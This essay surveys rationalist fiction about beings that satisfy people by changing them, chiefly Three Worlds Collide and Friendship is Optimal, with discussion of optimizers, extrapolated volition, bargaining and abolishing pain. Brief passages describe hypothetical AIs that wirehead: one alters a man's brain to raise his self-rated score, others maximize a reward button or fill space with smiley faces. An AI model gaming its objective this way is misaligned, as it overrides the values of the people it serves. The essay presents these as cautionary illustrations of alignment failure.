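# Stories about benevolent aliens and AIs that satisfy people's values by changing them

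## The stories and the ideas they assume

Since 2009, writers connected with a few blogs on human reasoning have published a small group of stories in which a being able to do almost anything wants people to be satisfied, but would find it easier to change them than to give them what they want. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), the being is an alien species, the Superhappies, who have removed pain from their own lives and intend to remove it from everyone else's. In Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), it is CelestAI, an artificial intelligence whose only task is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. Neither is hostile to humans, so the reader has to find a reason for resisting them other than the usual one.

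Rewriting a mind means changing it directly so that it wants, feels or values something different. A person's present values are what they care about before anyone rewrites their mind.

The theme is older than the blogs. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a state conditions its citizens from before birth to want the lives it has assigned them. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots with orders to guard humans from harm operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy. In Octavia Butler's *Xenogenesis* novels (1987–1989), aliens rescue the survivors of a nuclear war and insist on interbreeding with them. These novels are closer to *Three Worlds Collide*, and a commenter on that story recommended them as better.

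### Rationalist fiction

Both main stories belong to a genre that its readers call rationalist fiction. *Rat Traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk on rationalist writing in general, gives the usual account that the movement began in the comments section of Overcoming Bias. This was a group blog about cognitive biases and is now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. One prominent contributor was Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He started the forum LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of the blog.

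LessWrong describes the genre as fiction whose characters solve their problems by thinking, in a way that gives the reader a chance to find the answer first. Yudkowsky's *Rationalist Fiction* (19 March 2009) asked readers for examples. It excludes Sherlock Holmes because nobody can put down the book and do what Holmes does. It accepts A. E. van Vogt's *Null-A* novels, whose hero learned a method that other people in his society also use. Van Vogt tells the reader some of the method's principles and shows the hero applying them when he needs them. *Rationalist Fiction* names only one other work that does all this, Marc Stiegler's *David's Sling*.

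By then *Three Worlds Collide* was already seven weeks old. Neither it nor *Friendship is Optimal* fits the puzzle-solving description well, and hardly anyone in Iceman's story out-thinks CelestAI. They fit better with a second strand in LessWrong's account, stories that take a system's rules to their extreme conclusions and raise hard moral questions along the way. LessWrong also quotes Yudkowsky's reason for writing fiction: "Nonfiction conveys knowledge, fiction conveys experience." A story can put the reader beside a character who has to decide whether to accept a change to their mind, where an essay might state that people would be glad of the change once someone had made it.

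### How the two main stories came about

Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Collide* on Overcoming Bias in eight daily parts. The first appeared on 30 January 2009, according to *[SEQ RERUN] The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, an entry in a later community project to reread the old posts in order. The story came at the end of a run of posts on what a good future would contain. Most of these, from December 2008 and January 2009, are known as Fun Theory and discuss how much challenge, novelty and even pain a life worth living needs. The post directly before the story, "Value is Fragile", argued that a future that did not preserve human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. When a reader asked whether the story would better suit the planned new site, LessWrong, Yudkowsky replied that the site was not ready and that people were asking right then what sort of values aliens might have.

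The stated purpose was "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics". Metaethics asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A naturalistic answer appeals only to facts about the natural world, including facts about minds and how they evolved. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human crew meets the Babyeaters, a peaceful and scientific species whose morality centres on eating most of their own conscious children. Their word for "good" literally means to eat children, and their honour and friendship grew out of the emotions that once enforced the practice, so a human who argues with them about goodness has no shared meaning of the word to start from. The chapter also sets the story in a future where AI never worked. This is an odd premise for an author who worked almost entirely on AI, but it leaves the decisions to people.

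The science fiction novelist Peter Watts recommended the story while it was still coming out. *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (Watts, 2009) compared it to 1950s first-contact fiction as Jonathan Swift might have written it, and said that so far the action was mostly distressed people sitting round a conference table. Yudkowsky later said the story had been both widely popular and widely criticized.

Iceman's story reached a different audience. Iceman, a LessWrong member writing under a pen name, shared a draft on LessWrong before submitting the finished story to FIMFiction, the main archive of fan fiction about the animated series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. It appeared there on 14 November 2012. Iceman's announcement called it a story about an optimizer and thanked the LessWrong readers who had helped edit it.

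Most accounts of what Iceman was trying to do come from other people. The fan-run wiki TV Tropes says one aim was to draw attention to AI research and safety, and adds that readers sometimes miss the warning because CelestAI's world looks so pleasant. In *My Recent Polish MLP Magazine Interview!*, Petal Chatoyance (2016), who also writes pony fiction, said that Iceman had tried to write a horror story about an AI that conquers the world, and had perhaps failed to see that the result was "a completely desirable outcome". The two accounts agree on the intention, and both fit Iceman's own word "optimizer". Iceman let other authors use the setting, which fans call the Optimalverse, and Chatoyance wrote one of the best-known sequels, *Caelum Est Conterrens*.

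The table compares these stories. *Three Worlds Collide* has two endings, so the entries on the Superhappies describe what they propose. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on another fan wiki, All The Tropes, stresses that the Superhappies are far stronger than humanity and have announced that they intend to alter it. A commenter on Watts's post complained that the Superhappies offer only "the illusion of a choice".

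| Who does the rewriting | What they rewrite | Whether they ask consent | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Superhappies (*Three Worlds Collide*) | Humans, who would no longer feel pain | They put terms to one ship's crew, from a position of overwhelming strength | The Superhappies, by their own horror of suffering |
| The Superhappies (*Three Worlds Collide*) | Babyeaters, so that the children they eat are not conscious | They are prepared to use force | The Superhappies, by the same standard |
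| CelestAI (*Friendship is Optimal*) | Human minds, to suit a pony's body and world, with further changes on request | Yes, in spoken or written words, though the person need not understand what follows | CelestAI, by how far it satisfies the person's values |
| CelestAI (*Caelum Est Conterrens*) | A human mind over an immensely long life as a pony | Yes, under the same rule | CelestAI, by the same standard |

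### Optimizers, utility functions and wireheading

Both authors wrote for readers who already knew terms such as "optimizer." The word was common on Overcoming Bias, and the collected debate on AI between Hanson and Yudkowsky has a chapter on optimization. An optimizer is an agent that searches for whatever action makes some measured quantity as large as possible. The definition doesn't specify the quantity. A chess program optimizes for winning positions, and CelestAI optimizes for satisfied values.

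A utility function states the quantity. It is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good that state is by someone's values. Since an agent is seldom sure what an action will lead to, the standard theory has it weigh each outcome by its probability. If U(s) is the number for state s, and P(s | a) is the chance of reaching s by taking action a, the expected utility of the action is

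EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

with the sum running over all the states that might result. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

A hypothetical case shows how an AI meant to satisfy a man's values could end up changing them. Suppose the AI's utility function is the score, out of 100, that the man would give his own life, and that he now gives it 40. The AI could try to build him the life he wants, with a 90 percent chance of raising the score to 90 and a 10 percent chance of changing nothing. The expected utility of that plan is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85. Or it could alter his brain so that he is certain to score his existing life at 100. The AI would choose the second plan because its expected utility is higher, and it would probably take fewer resources too. The designer didn't specify whether the score should reflect the man's present values or the ones he would have after the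 operation. If the AI had to score both plans by his present values, the operation would leave him somewhere near 40, because it would bring him no closer to the life he wanted.

Terminal values are things people want for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else. Someone who wants money only to buy medicine for their sister doesn't value money terminally, and would lose nothing by getting the medicine free. Helping people by changing the means they use is ordinary and mostly harmless. The Superhappies' plan is harder to assess because some humans may terminally value a life that includes pain, while others put up with pain only because they have had no alternative.

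Wireheading means producing the signal of satisfaction directly, without the thing the signal stands for. The word recalls experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, and the rats repeatedly pressed a lever for the current. Machines could also wirehead. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined an AI that serves a "reward button", which people press when the AI pleases them. Such an AI might end up filling the solar system with ever larger stored numbers for total reward. Another, trained to make humans smile, might fill it with tiny smiley faces. Iceman evidently knew this kind of example, since in *Friendship is Optimal* CelestAI stops a minor AI that is about to release a plague to fix every human face in something like a smile. CelestAI is better designed because it attends to what people value rather than to their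 facial expressions, and the story is interesting for how much can still go wrong.

Uploading means running a copy of a person's mind on a computer, usually after destroying the brain to scan it. Nobody has done this to a human being. In Iceman's story, CelestAI invents the procedure, and people who undergo it "emigrate" to Equestria, the simulated country where they live on as ponies. Uploading matters to the plot mainly because a mind stored as data can be inspected and edited. CelestAI can read what an emigrant values and is technically able to change any of it.

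### Extrapolated volition

The 2004 essay also contains this circle's most careful attempt to say what helping a person would mean if it meant neither obeying them nor changing them. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B.

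Yudkowsky lists six things that a friend who knows where the diamond is could do: advise Fred to switch boxes, let him look inside, hand him box B, burn box A, secretly move the diamond, or let him choose badly and learn to be careful. All six would change Fred's knowledge, habits or surroundings but leave his wish for a diamond unchanged. The list omits the option that the stories are about, which is to make Fred love empty boxes.

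Yudkowsky then gives four ways to say what is wrong with simply handing over box A. Fred will be disappointed, and would have been happier with box B. He will look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. He would have chosen B if he had known the facts. The essay treats these as descriptions of one problem, but only the last two still apply if Fred is changed to love empty boxes. He would then feel no disappointment or regret, but the last two concern what he wanted before anyone changed him.

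For humanity as a whole, the essay proposes that an AI should act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and had matured together. This is extrapolated volition, and it is *coherent* where different people's wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. The AI works this out using a model of people's minds, without changing the people themselves.

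How far to trust the result depends on three measures, which Yudkowsky called ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is only a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with it at short distance, need long education and argument at medium distance, and find it incomprehensible at long distance.

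Extrapolation can overrule a person's decision. In a second example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred's real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This example is closer to the stories than the diamond example because it relies on what Fred would want if his feelings changed. That step is justified because Fred already wants to become someone without hatred.

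Yudkowsky saw that people could easily abuse the idea, and added that one human helping another should go no further than the other would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still says no, the helper should accept his answer. A very powerful helper needs different precautions, because a genie that merely obeys a wish can kill the person who made it.

The essay sets a higher standard for the AI to act than to hold back. Yudkowsky supposes that humanity's remote future selves will very probably prize cheesecake for reasons that no one alive could follow. That might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes now, but a poor one for filling everyone's life with them. A warning from a distant future self deserves a hearing even when its reasons are obscure, but an instruction to do something specific needs far more agreement. It is hard to say whether abolishing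 pain would be more like heeding a warning or following an instruction. The Superhappies see it as preventing something terrible, but to the humans, whose nervous systems they would have to rebuild, it looks more like filling everyone's life with cheesecake.

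## The Superhappies' offer to merge three species' values

Most of *Three Worlds Collide* takes place around the conference table of a human research ship, the Impossible Possible World. Akon, a professional administrator, chairs the conference, hearing everyone's advice and then deciding alone. People in this future travel by starlines, wormholes that open near stars and connect systems too far apart for a telescope in one to show the other. When a starline at the colony system of Huygens flares up, the ship goes through to find out why and comes out beside the debris of a nova. The explosion had lit up every starline leading to that star, giving anyone who lived one jump away the same reason to investigate, and two other species also come.

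### The meeting at the nova

The humans first meet the Babyeaters, whose ship is so much weaker than theirs that they could break any shield it put up. The Babyeaters put up no shield and instead send an enormous quantity of data, and the humans send some back. A day later, the human crew understands enough to be horrified. A Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, and those it eats are old enough to talk and protest. The child's brain is a hard crystal that takes about a month to digest, and the human ship's Engineer thinks the child is probably in great pain during that time.

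The ship's Pilot wants to destroy the alien vessel, keep the advantage of surprise and return with an army. The Master of Fandom, the crew's expert on literature, asks what would happen when the rescued children grew up. The Pilot suggests altering their genes so that they have only one child at a time. The ship's psychologist answers that they would loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies, and that killing them would be kinder. Akon refuses to fire because the Babyeaters have not attacked, even after learning that humans do not eat their young. The Babyeaters have composed a long poem to persuade the humans to adopt the practice.

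The Superhappies arrive while the crew is still arguing. They seem to use one chemical system for both genes and thoughts, so they share their minds during sex and feel each other's pleasure and distress. They do not lie, though they can withhold information. Their ordinary crew breaks down on learning about the Babyeater children, and command passes to three officers from a tradition of suppressing their own feelings to help others. Their leader, the Lady 3rd, tells the humans that her people have rid themselves of bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict, and that human suffering hurts them. Akon replies that humans chose to live this way. She answers that the choice matters less under her values than under his, and that human children never made it.

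### What each species would give up

Before Akon speaks to her again, his officers try to judge how strong the Superhappies are. The ship's Programmer compares the length of the aliens' replies with the time they took, and estimates that the aliens think 15 to 30 times as fast as humans. He puts their technology two hundred years ahead, in years as humans experience them. Their ship is feeding on the nova's dust and growing by 2 percent an hour, so it can split in two every 35 hours. If the dust lasted, one ship could become more than 16,000 in under three weeks. The Programmer concludes that humans could neither win a war nor escape one.

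When Akon asks the Lady 3rd what her people intend, she proposes a starting point for further negotiation. The three species would combine their utility functions until they "mutually satisfice", meaning that each finds the result good enough, though perhaps none finds it best. Anyone who demands a change would have to compensate the species that makes it.

| Species | What it would give up or take on | What it would receive | If it refuses |
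|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | They would eat their young only before the young are conscious. The young would still flee, scream and make simple spoken objections. They would also lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Humans and Superhappies would have extra infants and eat most of them | The Superhappies expect a refusal and will use force |
| Humans | They would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and would eat most of their extra infants just before consciousness | Superhappies who make art that humans enjoy and have a sense of humour, and a gift that should deepen love | The Lady 3rd hopes that humans will be "more reasonable" |
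| Superhappies | They would seek pleasure in more complex ways, if the total does not fall much. They would learn humour, but not lying, and would eat infants too | An end to the suffering that distresses them, and sex with the other species by mechanical aids | No one present could force them |

Humans would make a concession to the Babyeaters as well as receive one from the Superhappies. The extra infants are offered in return for changing the Babyeaters, which both of the other species want. Some readers thought this a small concession. One explained that he objected to eating people only because it involved killing conscious beings or catching diseases, and neither would apply.

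The concessions may not be worth much to the species receiving them. Babyeaters honour the eating of children because parents love the children and sacrifice them anyway. By those values, eating an infant that has never had a mind may be no sacrifice, and a galaxy full of people doing so may look like a parody of virtue. As one reader pointed out, no human had asked the Superhappies to acquire a sense of humour either, so the humans could have told them to stay as they were and asked for better terms in return. Under that reader's terms, people would lose only bodily pain and the worst anxiety and depression. Another reader suggested leaving pain switched off from birth but letting people turn it on, which would have met the Superhappies' complaint about children. The Lady 3rd invites negotiation, but nobody on the ship makes a counter-offer.

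### What the humans had planned for the Babyeaters

Just before the offer, the Master of Fandom summarized the crew's best ideas for dealing with the Babyeaters. Humans would ask the Superhappies to alter the children's minds so they never grew up wanting to eat their own young. They would sterilize the adults and imprison any who could neither be sterilized nor persuaded to surrender. If prison cost too much, they would kill most of those adults and keep enough alive to pass their culture on to the children. The Superhappies would supply the technology for the invasion, and humans would supply the labour and capital.

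Akon and several of the crew have noticed that this plan leaves out what the Superhappies are supposed to do about humans. Each stronger species cannot bear the suffering that the weaker one allows its children, and plans to change the weaker species to end it. The humans, however, had planned to take more and give less than the Superhappies. "We weren't exactly thinking about how to compensate them," Akon says. He believes that the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms even if they had been the weaker side, and that humans with the upper hand might have imposed their will on the Babyeaters and sent the Superhappies away.

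The obvious reply is that being digested alive for a month is far worse than a stubbed toe or a broken heart, and someone can consistently hold that only the first justifies force. This seems right, but it relies on a human judgement about how much suffering is too much. The Superhappies set a lower limit, and they have no more reason to adopt the human one than humans have to adopt the Babyeaters'. One reader opposed a war on the Babyeaters for the more practical reason that the next species to disagree with humans might be stronger than they are, and humans would then want it to have a habit of leaving others alone.

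### Akon's case for accepting and the Pilot's for refusing

The Engineer then reports that one constant in the Babyeaters' physics differs from the human value by ten orders of magnitude. The Babyeaters' value is correct. Human physicists had hidden it because it implies that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can make a star explode as a supernova, which also destroys its starlines. The Pilot immediately proposes waiting for the Superhappies to leave and then destroying the main star of the system the crew is in. This would kill the crew but leave the Superhappies with no route to human space.

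Akon's first objection to the plan is that it would also cut everyone off from the Babyeaters, so nobody could reach their children, who would go on dying. He admits that the Superhappies will turn humans into "something less than human", but he doesn't think it will be very much less, because people would still have art, stories and love.

Akon also appeals to the Prisoner's Dilemma from game theory, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. He had already relied on the dilemma when he refused to fire on the Babyeaters. He now reasons that any species able to destroy its own stars must have learned to cooperate, or it would not have survived to travel between them. He thinks the Superhappies have cooperated as fairly as they can, so humans should do the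 same. He tells the Lady 3rd that he is personally inclined to accept, but warns her that other humans may decide differently.

The Pilot says "No" before anyone else has spoken. He adds little except that the Superhappies would make people inhuman and that humans must not allow it. He does not dispute that the terms are fair. His view makes most sense as a claim about what anyone can sensibly trade. Someone who sells a house is still there to enjoy the money, but the Superhappies' deal would change the person making it. His position is weaker because he had been willing to do much the same to the Babyeaters, and when Akon mentions the children he looks as though he is "being slowly torn in half".

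Akon's argument also has a weakness, which one reader spotted. When the humans were the stronger party, they counted keeping the peace with the Babyeaters as cooperation, and destroying their ship and reforming them by force as defection. By that standard, the Superhappies are already defecting. Moments after Akon accepts, the Lady 3rd asks whether humans are allied with the Babyeater ship. He says no without thinking, and the Superhappies destroy it. Yudkowsky later explained that the Superhappies thought they had offered the Babyeaters cooperation, and that the Babyeaters had defected by refusing. So to the Superhappies, cooperating means agreeing to merge values, and a species that only wants to be left in peace is not cooperating. Akon seems to switch from the humans' meaning of cooperation to the Superhappies' without noticing.

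### A bargaining example

People can agree about the terms and still disagree about whether they are fair. To see why, suppose each species scores three possible outcomes from 0 to 100, with numbers invented for this example. Each uses only its present values, because a species whose values had been changed might give even a conquest a high score.

| Outcome | Humans | Superhappies | Babyeaters |
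|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves everyone else alone | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| The merger, with compensation | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| The Superhappies impose the same changes and pay nothing | 25 | 85 | 10 |

Humans rate being left alone at only 60, partly because Babyeater children would go on dying. The Superhappies do slightly better if they don't change, since they wouldn't have to learn to joke or eat infants.

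Compared with being left alone, humans lose 15 points in the merger and the Babyeaters lose 50, while the Superhappies gain 55, so the merger looks like a demand by the strong for their own benefit. It looks generous when compared with change by force, because humans and Babyeaters gain 20 points each and the Superhappies give up 10 that they could have kept. Akon describes it in roughly this second way.

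The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the dispute is over which baseline to use. Theories of bargaining usually start from what will happen if the talks fail. On the ship, the Superhappies would then use force, since the psychologist tells the Pilot that they are not offering the option of saying no. But this means the Superhappies themselves would cause the outcome that their offer is compared with. Similarly, a mugger who hands back the bus fare leaves the victim better off than one who keeps everything, but the exchange is still unfair.

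Leaving each species alone is not a neutral baseline for judging the offer, because the Babyeaters would go on eating conscious children, and hardly anyone involved thinks they are entitled to do that. A human who thinks humanity is entitled to be left alone but the Babyeaters are not needs a reason for the difference, and the best one is probably the scale of the children's suffering.

Akon and the Pilot could agree on all the game theory and still disagree about how to score the merger. Suppose we add a fourth outcome to the same numbers, in which the Superhappies reform the Babyeaters but humans escape. Humans score it at 75, leaving aside any losses from the escape. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, humans must score defecting alone (75) highest, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection (60), and cooperating while the other side defects (25). The merger is mutual cooperation, and its score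 of 45 is below that of mutual defection, so there is no dilemma and humans should simply refuse. Someone like Akon, who cares greatly about the children and less about losing pain, might score the merger at 65. The scores are then in the right order and his argument works.

### Objections to the terms

Several readers denied that the Superhappies had bargained with the Babyeaters, since the Lady 3rd expected from the start to need force. One reader took the Babyeaters' refusal as evidence that the offer was unfair, since they might have proposed a fair compromise themselves if they had been the stronger side. Another said a real negotiation could have started with the Superhappies offering more until they reached terms the Babyeaters would accept, even if the Superhappies could not accept those terms themselves. The two sides would then look for something in between.

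In the example, the Superhappies would have to find something worth another 50 points to the Babyeaters, and there may be no such thing. If there isn't, they can only tolerate the baby-eating or stop it by force, and whatever they give in return is more like the compensation a government gives for land it has seized than a price two parties have agreed on. The Superhappies do intend to compensate the Babyeaters. When a reader asked why they adopted some of the Babyeaters' values even though the talks had failed, Yudkowsky answered that they were being nice.

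A reader raised another objection by asking what would become of the Superhappies if they kept meeting new species and changing a little for each. Suppose, as a simplification, that every merger gives equal weight to the two sides. The Superhappies' original values would then make up half of the mixture after one meeting, a quarter after two, and less than 0.1 percent after ten. If they instead gave every species met so far, including themselves, an equal share, their original values would make up 1/(n + 1) of the mixture after n meetings, or about 9 percent after ten. That share falls more slowly but still approaches zero.

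The Superhappies may not mind being changed by later mergers. Yudkowsky said that they lack humans' attachment to keeping their current selves intact, and their only stated limit is that their total pleasure must not fall much. The objection matters more to humans, who would be accepting all the later mergers with this one.

Readers also found that the rule would reward some ugly tactics, because the merger weighs values by who is present. One proposed wiping out the Babyeaters first, so that not even a diluted form of their values could enter the merged civilization. Another proposed blowing up Earth's sun to break the human starline network into separate pockets. The Superhappies would have to compromise with each pocket, so the final mixture would include more of humanity's values. A third reader saw the same incentive in Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated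 volition. Anyone who expected other people's wishes to outweigh their own would have a motive to get rid of those people before the AI started counting wishes.

### How readers chose between two endings

At the end of Chapter 5, the Pilot lunges forward. The Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and has sworn never to take command, stands behind "his target." Only the Confessor may carry a stunner, to use on someone who has gone insane. He swings it, and the chapter ends before the reader learns whom he hits.

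Yudkowsky had written two endings and promised to publish both. In the first, the Confessor stuns the Pilot. The second would count as the true ending only if a reader suggested it in the comments before the first appeared the next day. Yudkowsky took the idea from visual novels, interactive stories that often have several endings, and later described it as a "Solve this or the story ends sadly" puzzle.

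The solution was to destroy Huygens, the star between the meeting place and Earth. This would cut the Superhappies' route to human space but still let them reach the Babyeaters. Destroying the star at the meeting place, which had starlines to all three species, would also save humanity, but it would abandon the Babyeater children. One commenter worked out the solution from the layout of the starlines, and added that he might not do it, depending on how many people lived at Huygens. Others guessed that the Confessor's target was Akon. Both guesses were right, and the second ending became the true one.

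Yudkowsky published the first, the Normal Ending, on 4 February 2009, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, the chapter's entry in the later rereading project. In this ending, humanity accepts the offer. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, and on Earth so many people do the same that the government stops publishing figures and hides the bodies from the Superhappies, who would have tried to prevent the suicides. Many parents kill their children as well as themselves. Akon thinks the survivors will regret those deaths far more once they think more like Superhappies, just as they will regret not having eaten the infants' bodies.

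The Superhappies' ships, once hideous, come down as shifting crystal that a human or a Babyeater would find beautiful, because the Superhappies have already changed their own tastes. Akon pinches his arm hard to feel pain for the last time, then goes aboard. The chapter ends with "And he lived happily ever after."

A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* thought that the Superhappies had blundered by their own standards by leaving people no acceptable choice and driving them to despair, which a species that wants everyone to be happy should have foreseen. Someone replied that the Superhappies had never been good at predicting humans. Yudkowsky had similarly said that they are poor at modelling any mind they cannot have sex with. If so, they are poorly placed to judge how much people would lose by being changed, and the compensation they offer is partly guesswork.

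In the True Ending the Confessor stuns Akon. He admits that Akon was sane, but says that Akon would have kept his word. The ship returns to Huygens, where fifteen billion people live, and the crew announces that the starline to Earth will fail in three hours and forty-one minutes and that everyone left in the system will die soon afterwards. They make the announcement by betting almost everything they own on it in the colony's prediction market, because that is the quickest way to be believed.

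The president of the colony's central clearinghouse replies that this is too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the children. With eight hours, she could call in ships from Earth and evacuate the whole planet. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, but her Confessor stuns her. The star explodes on schedule. The crew's last report to humanity ends with the Pilot shouting, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

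The crew was probably not foolish to act without waiting another five hours. The Superhappies had said that they would deal with the Babyeaters first and that this would take weeks, so the crew might have had time. But in the Normal Ending, a Superhappy ship follows the humans home almost at once, offering help with urgent requests.

Whether it was right to destroy Huygens without waiting to save its fifteen billion people depends partly on how many humans live elsewhere, which Yudkowsky never states. Suppose there are a trillion, and the Superhappies' change is as bad for each of them as death. Waiting would then be worth it only if the delay raised the chance of their capture by less than 1.5 percentage points. If the change is a tenth as bad as death, the threshold is 15 points. Someone who thinks the change is no great loss would see no reason to destroy Huygens at all.

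All The Tropes lists a preference for the Normal Ending among the most common reactions to the story, and attributes it to how Yudkowsky portrayed the aliens. The Superhappies have friends, make new things and cross space out of curiosity, whereas people fear a life of pure pleasure because they picture a rat pressing a lever. While the story was still being published, Yudkowsky wrote that the Superhappies were as nice as aliens could be while remaining opposed to human values, so nice that "some of my readers find themselves agreeing with their arguments".

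## Whether abolishing pain would take away anything worth keeping

In Chapter 3, the Lady 3rd argues against human pain before she proposes any terms. She tells Akon that humans prefer not to feel pain, and that her own people acted on the same preference as soon as they had the technology. She is puzzled that humans did not. Adults seem to dislike pain while holding elaborate theories in its favour, so she avoids the theories by turning to children. Her argument has five steps, though she never states the fourth.

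1. Humans prefer the absence of pain to its presence.
2. When adults defend pain anyway, they rely on complicated theories about its value.
3. Children in pain hold no such theories, and "only call for it to stop".
4. Nobody can justify a person's pain by a theory which that person does not share.
5. So adult theories cannot justify children's pain, and anyone able to end it should do so.

The first step is true of most people if everything else stays the same. A runner may choose a painful training plan, but would probably prefer to get the same fitness without the pain. The second step leaves out the plainest defence of pain, which is that it stops people from injuring themselves. This defence applies to everyone, including babies, and doesn't depend on suffering having any meaning.

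The third step fits a baby better than a ten-year-old, who may put up with bruises to learn to skate. Even a crying baby wants one particular pain to stop, which is different from wanting never to feel pain. One reader thought the aliens should invite human infants to leave their parents and join them, and that every infant would rightly accept. Another replied that the mind of a child a few months old isn't developed enough to consent.

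The fourth step is false as it stands. Parents are right to vaccinate a baby who wants the needle out and knows nothing about immunity. The Lady 3rd could answer that they are right only because they have no painless vaccine. Her principle would then be that adults may let a child suffer only for a benefit to the child that they cannot provide painlessly. That is much harder to reject, but it makes her conclusion depend on whether something painless could do for children what pain does. A reader who sided with the Superhappies accepted this condition, and said that if humans needed a painful childhood to explore and learn, the aliens ought to find that convincing.

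### Akon's reply from sympathy

Before the Lady 3rd brings up children, Akon tries to show that she also thinks some pain is worth having. Her people feel others' suffering as their own, and he supposes they would think less of themselves if they didn't. He says humans feel the same way about their own pain.

She replies that he has confused a high likelihood with a high posterior probability. The likelihood here is the chance that her people would still feel sympathetic pain if they prized it. The posterior is the chance that they prize it, given that they still feel it. Suppose Akon had begun by thinking it 10 percent likely that they prize it. If they do, they would still have it with 95 percent probability, and if they don't, they might still have it with 90 percent probability, because they never got round to removing it. By Bayes's theorem the posterior is

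(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.105,

so Akon's evidence has moved him from 10 percent to 10.5. The numbers are invented, but the Lady 3rd does give a reason for the second of them. A general ability to feel what others feel is simpler than one that leaves out pain, and her people thought it unlikely that they would meet a species that had reached the stars without curing its own suffering. If they ever met one that they couldn't cure, they would remove their sympathetic pain and replace it with an urge to relieve the pain of others.

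One reader noticed that humans could offer the same excuse as the Superhappies, who keep their own pain because removing it would be complicated. Humans keep theirs because they don't know how to remove it without damaging other things they value. The Superhappies might then offer to do the work, but humans would have good reason to doubt the aliens' skill. The Superhappies' first message showed a human birth as something to prolong, because giving birth is the greatest pleasure they know.

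This is a better reply than Akon's, although it only justifies waiting until the aliens understand humans well enough. In the meantime, the Superhappies suffer from sympathy they have not edited out of themselves, while much of the harm from human caution falls on children who had no say in it.

### Pearce's plan to keep the signal and remove the hurt

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since 1995 that humans should do to themselves roughly what the Superhappies did. His online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including animals. This makes him more consistent than the Superhappies, who, as one reader of the story complained, worry about human infants but never mention cats, chimps or dolphins.

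Pearce (2026) holds that something painless could in principle perform every function of suffering. Pain alerts an animal to damage and makes it pull away, and he thinks any distinctive signal that reliably made the animal respond would work as well. He proposes replacing pain with what he calls information-sensitive gradients of bliss. People's moods would still rise and fall with events but would never become unpleasant. As an illustration, he told Raal (2025) in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* that if human feeling now runs from −10 to +10, engineered feeling might run from +70 to +100.

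The simplest way to convert one scale into the other is to turn each present feeling x into 85 + 1.5x. Suppose that leaving a hand on a hot stove now feels like −8 and taking it off feels like +2. On the new scale these become 73 and 88, so taking the hand off is still much better. An agent that maximizes expected utility would make the same choices on either scale if the conversion applied to every outcome.

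Moving people to Pearce's scale might change which risks of death are worth taking. Suppose death counts as 0 on both scales, since the dead feel nothing, and a treatment would raise someone from 0 to +5 on today's scale but kills one patient in ten. On today's scale its expected value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is better than staying at 0. On Pearce's scale the same treatment would raise the patient from 85 to 92.5, so its expected value is 0.9 × 92.5 = 83.25. That is worse than staying at 85, so the patient should refuse. People with so much to lose might become very cautious and explore less.

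A more serious difficulty is that human brains are not expected utility maximizers. In *Serious Stories* (8 January 2009), Yudkowsky pointed out that they have separate circuits for positive and negative feedback. Pain also interrupts whatever a person is doing. One commenter on the essay observed that people can learn to sleep in a ship's engine room but cannot ignore a stubbed toe, and thought we could safely make pain possible to ignore. But people may pull a hand off a hot stove because they cannot ignore the pain. To replace pain, a fall from 88 to 73 in the middle of a blissful afternoon would have to be just as hard to ignore. Yudkowsky guessed that this is possible, and that an urge to avoid certain things could replace pain without being intolerable.

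### People who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they have no replacement for it. In many of them, a fault in the gene SCN9A prevents the pain signal from starting. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* (2024) explains that this gene encodes a channel in sensory nerve cells that starts the signal by amplifying small changes in voltage.

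*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2010) describes three sisters with SCN9A mutations, aged 15, 5 and 3. The girls could feel a light touch or a pinprick but did not mind a hard squeeze of the Achilles tendon. They had burned themselves, broken bones, lost toes and bitten off the tips of their tongues, with little distress. One girl's broken shoulder was discovered because it swelled, and another's broken shin because she limped.

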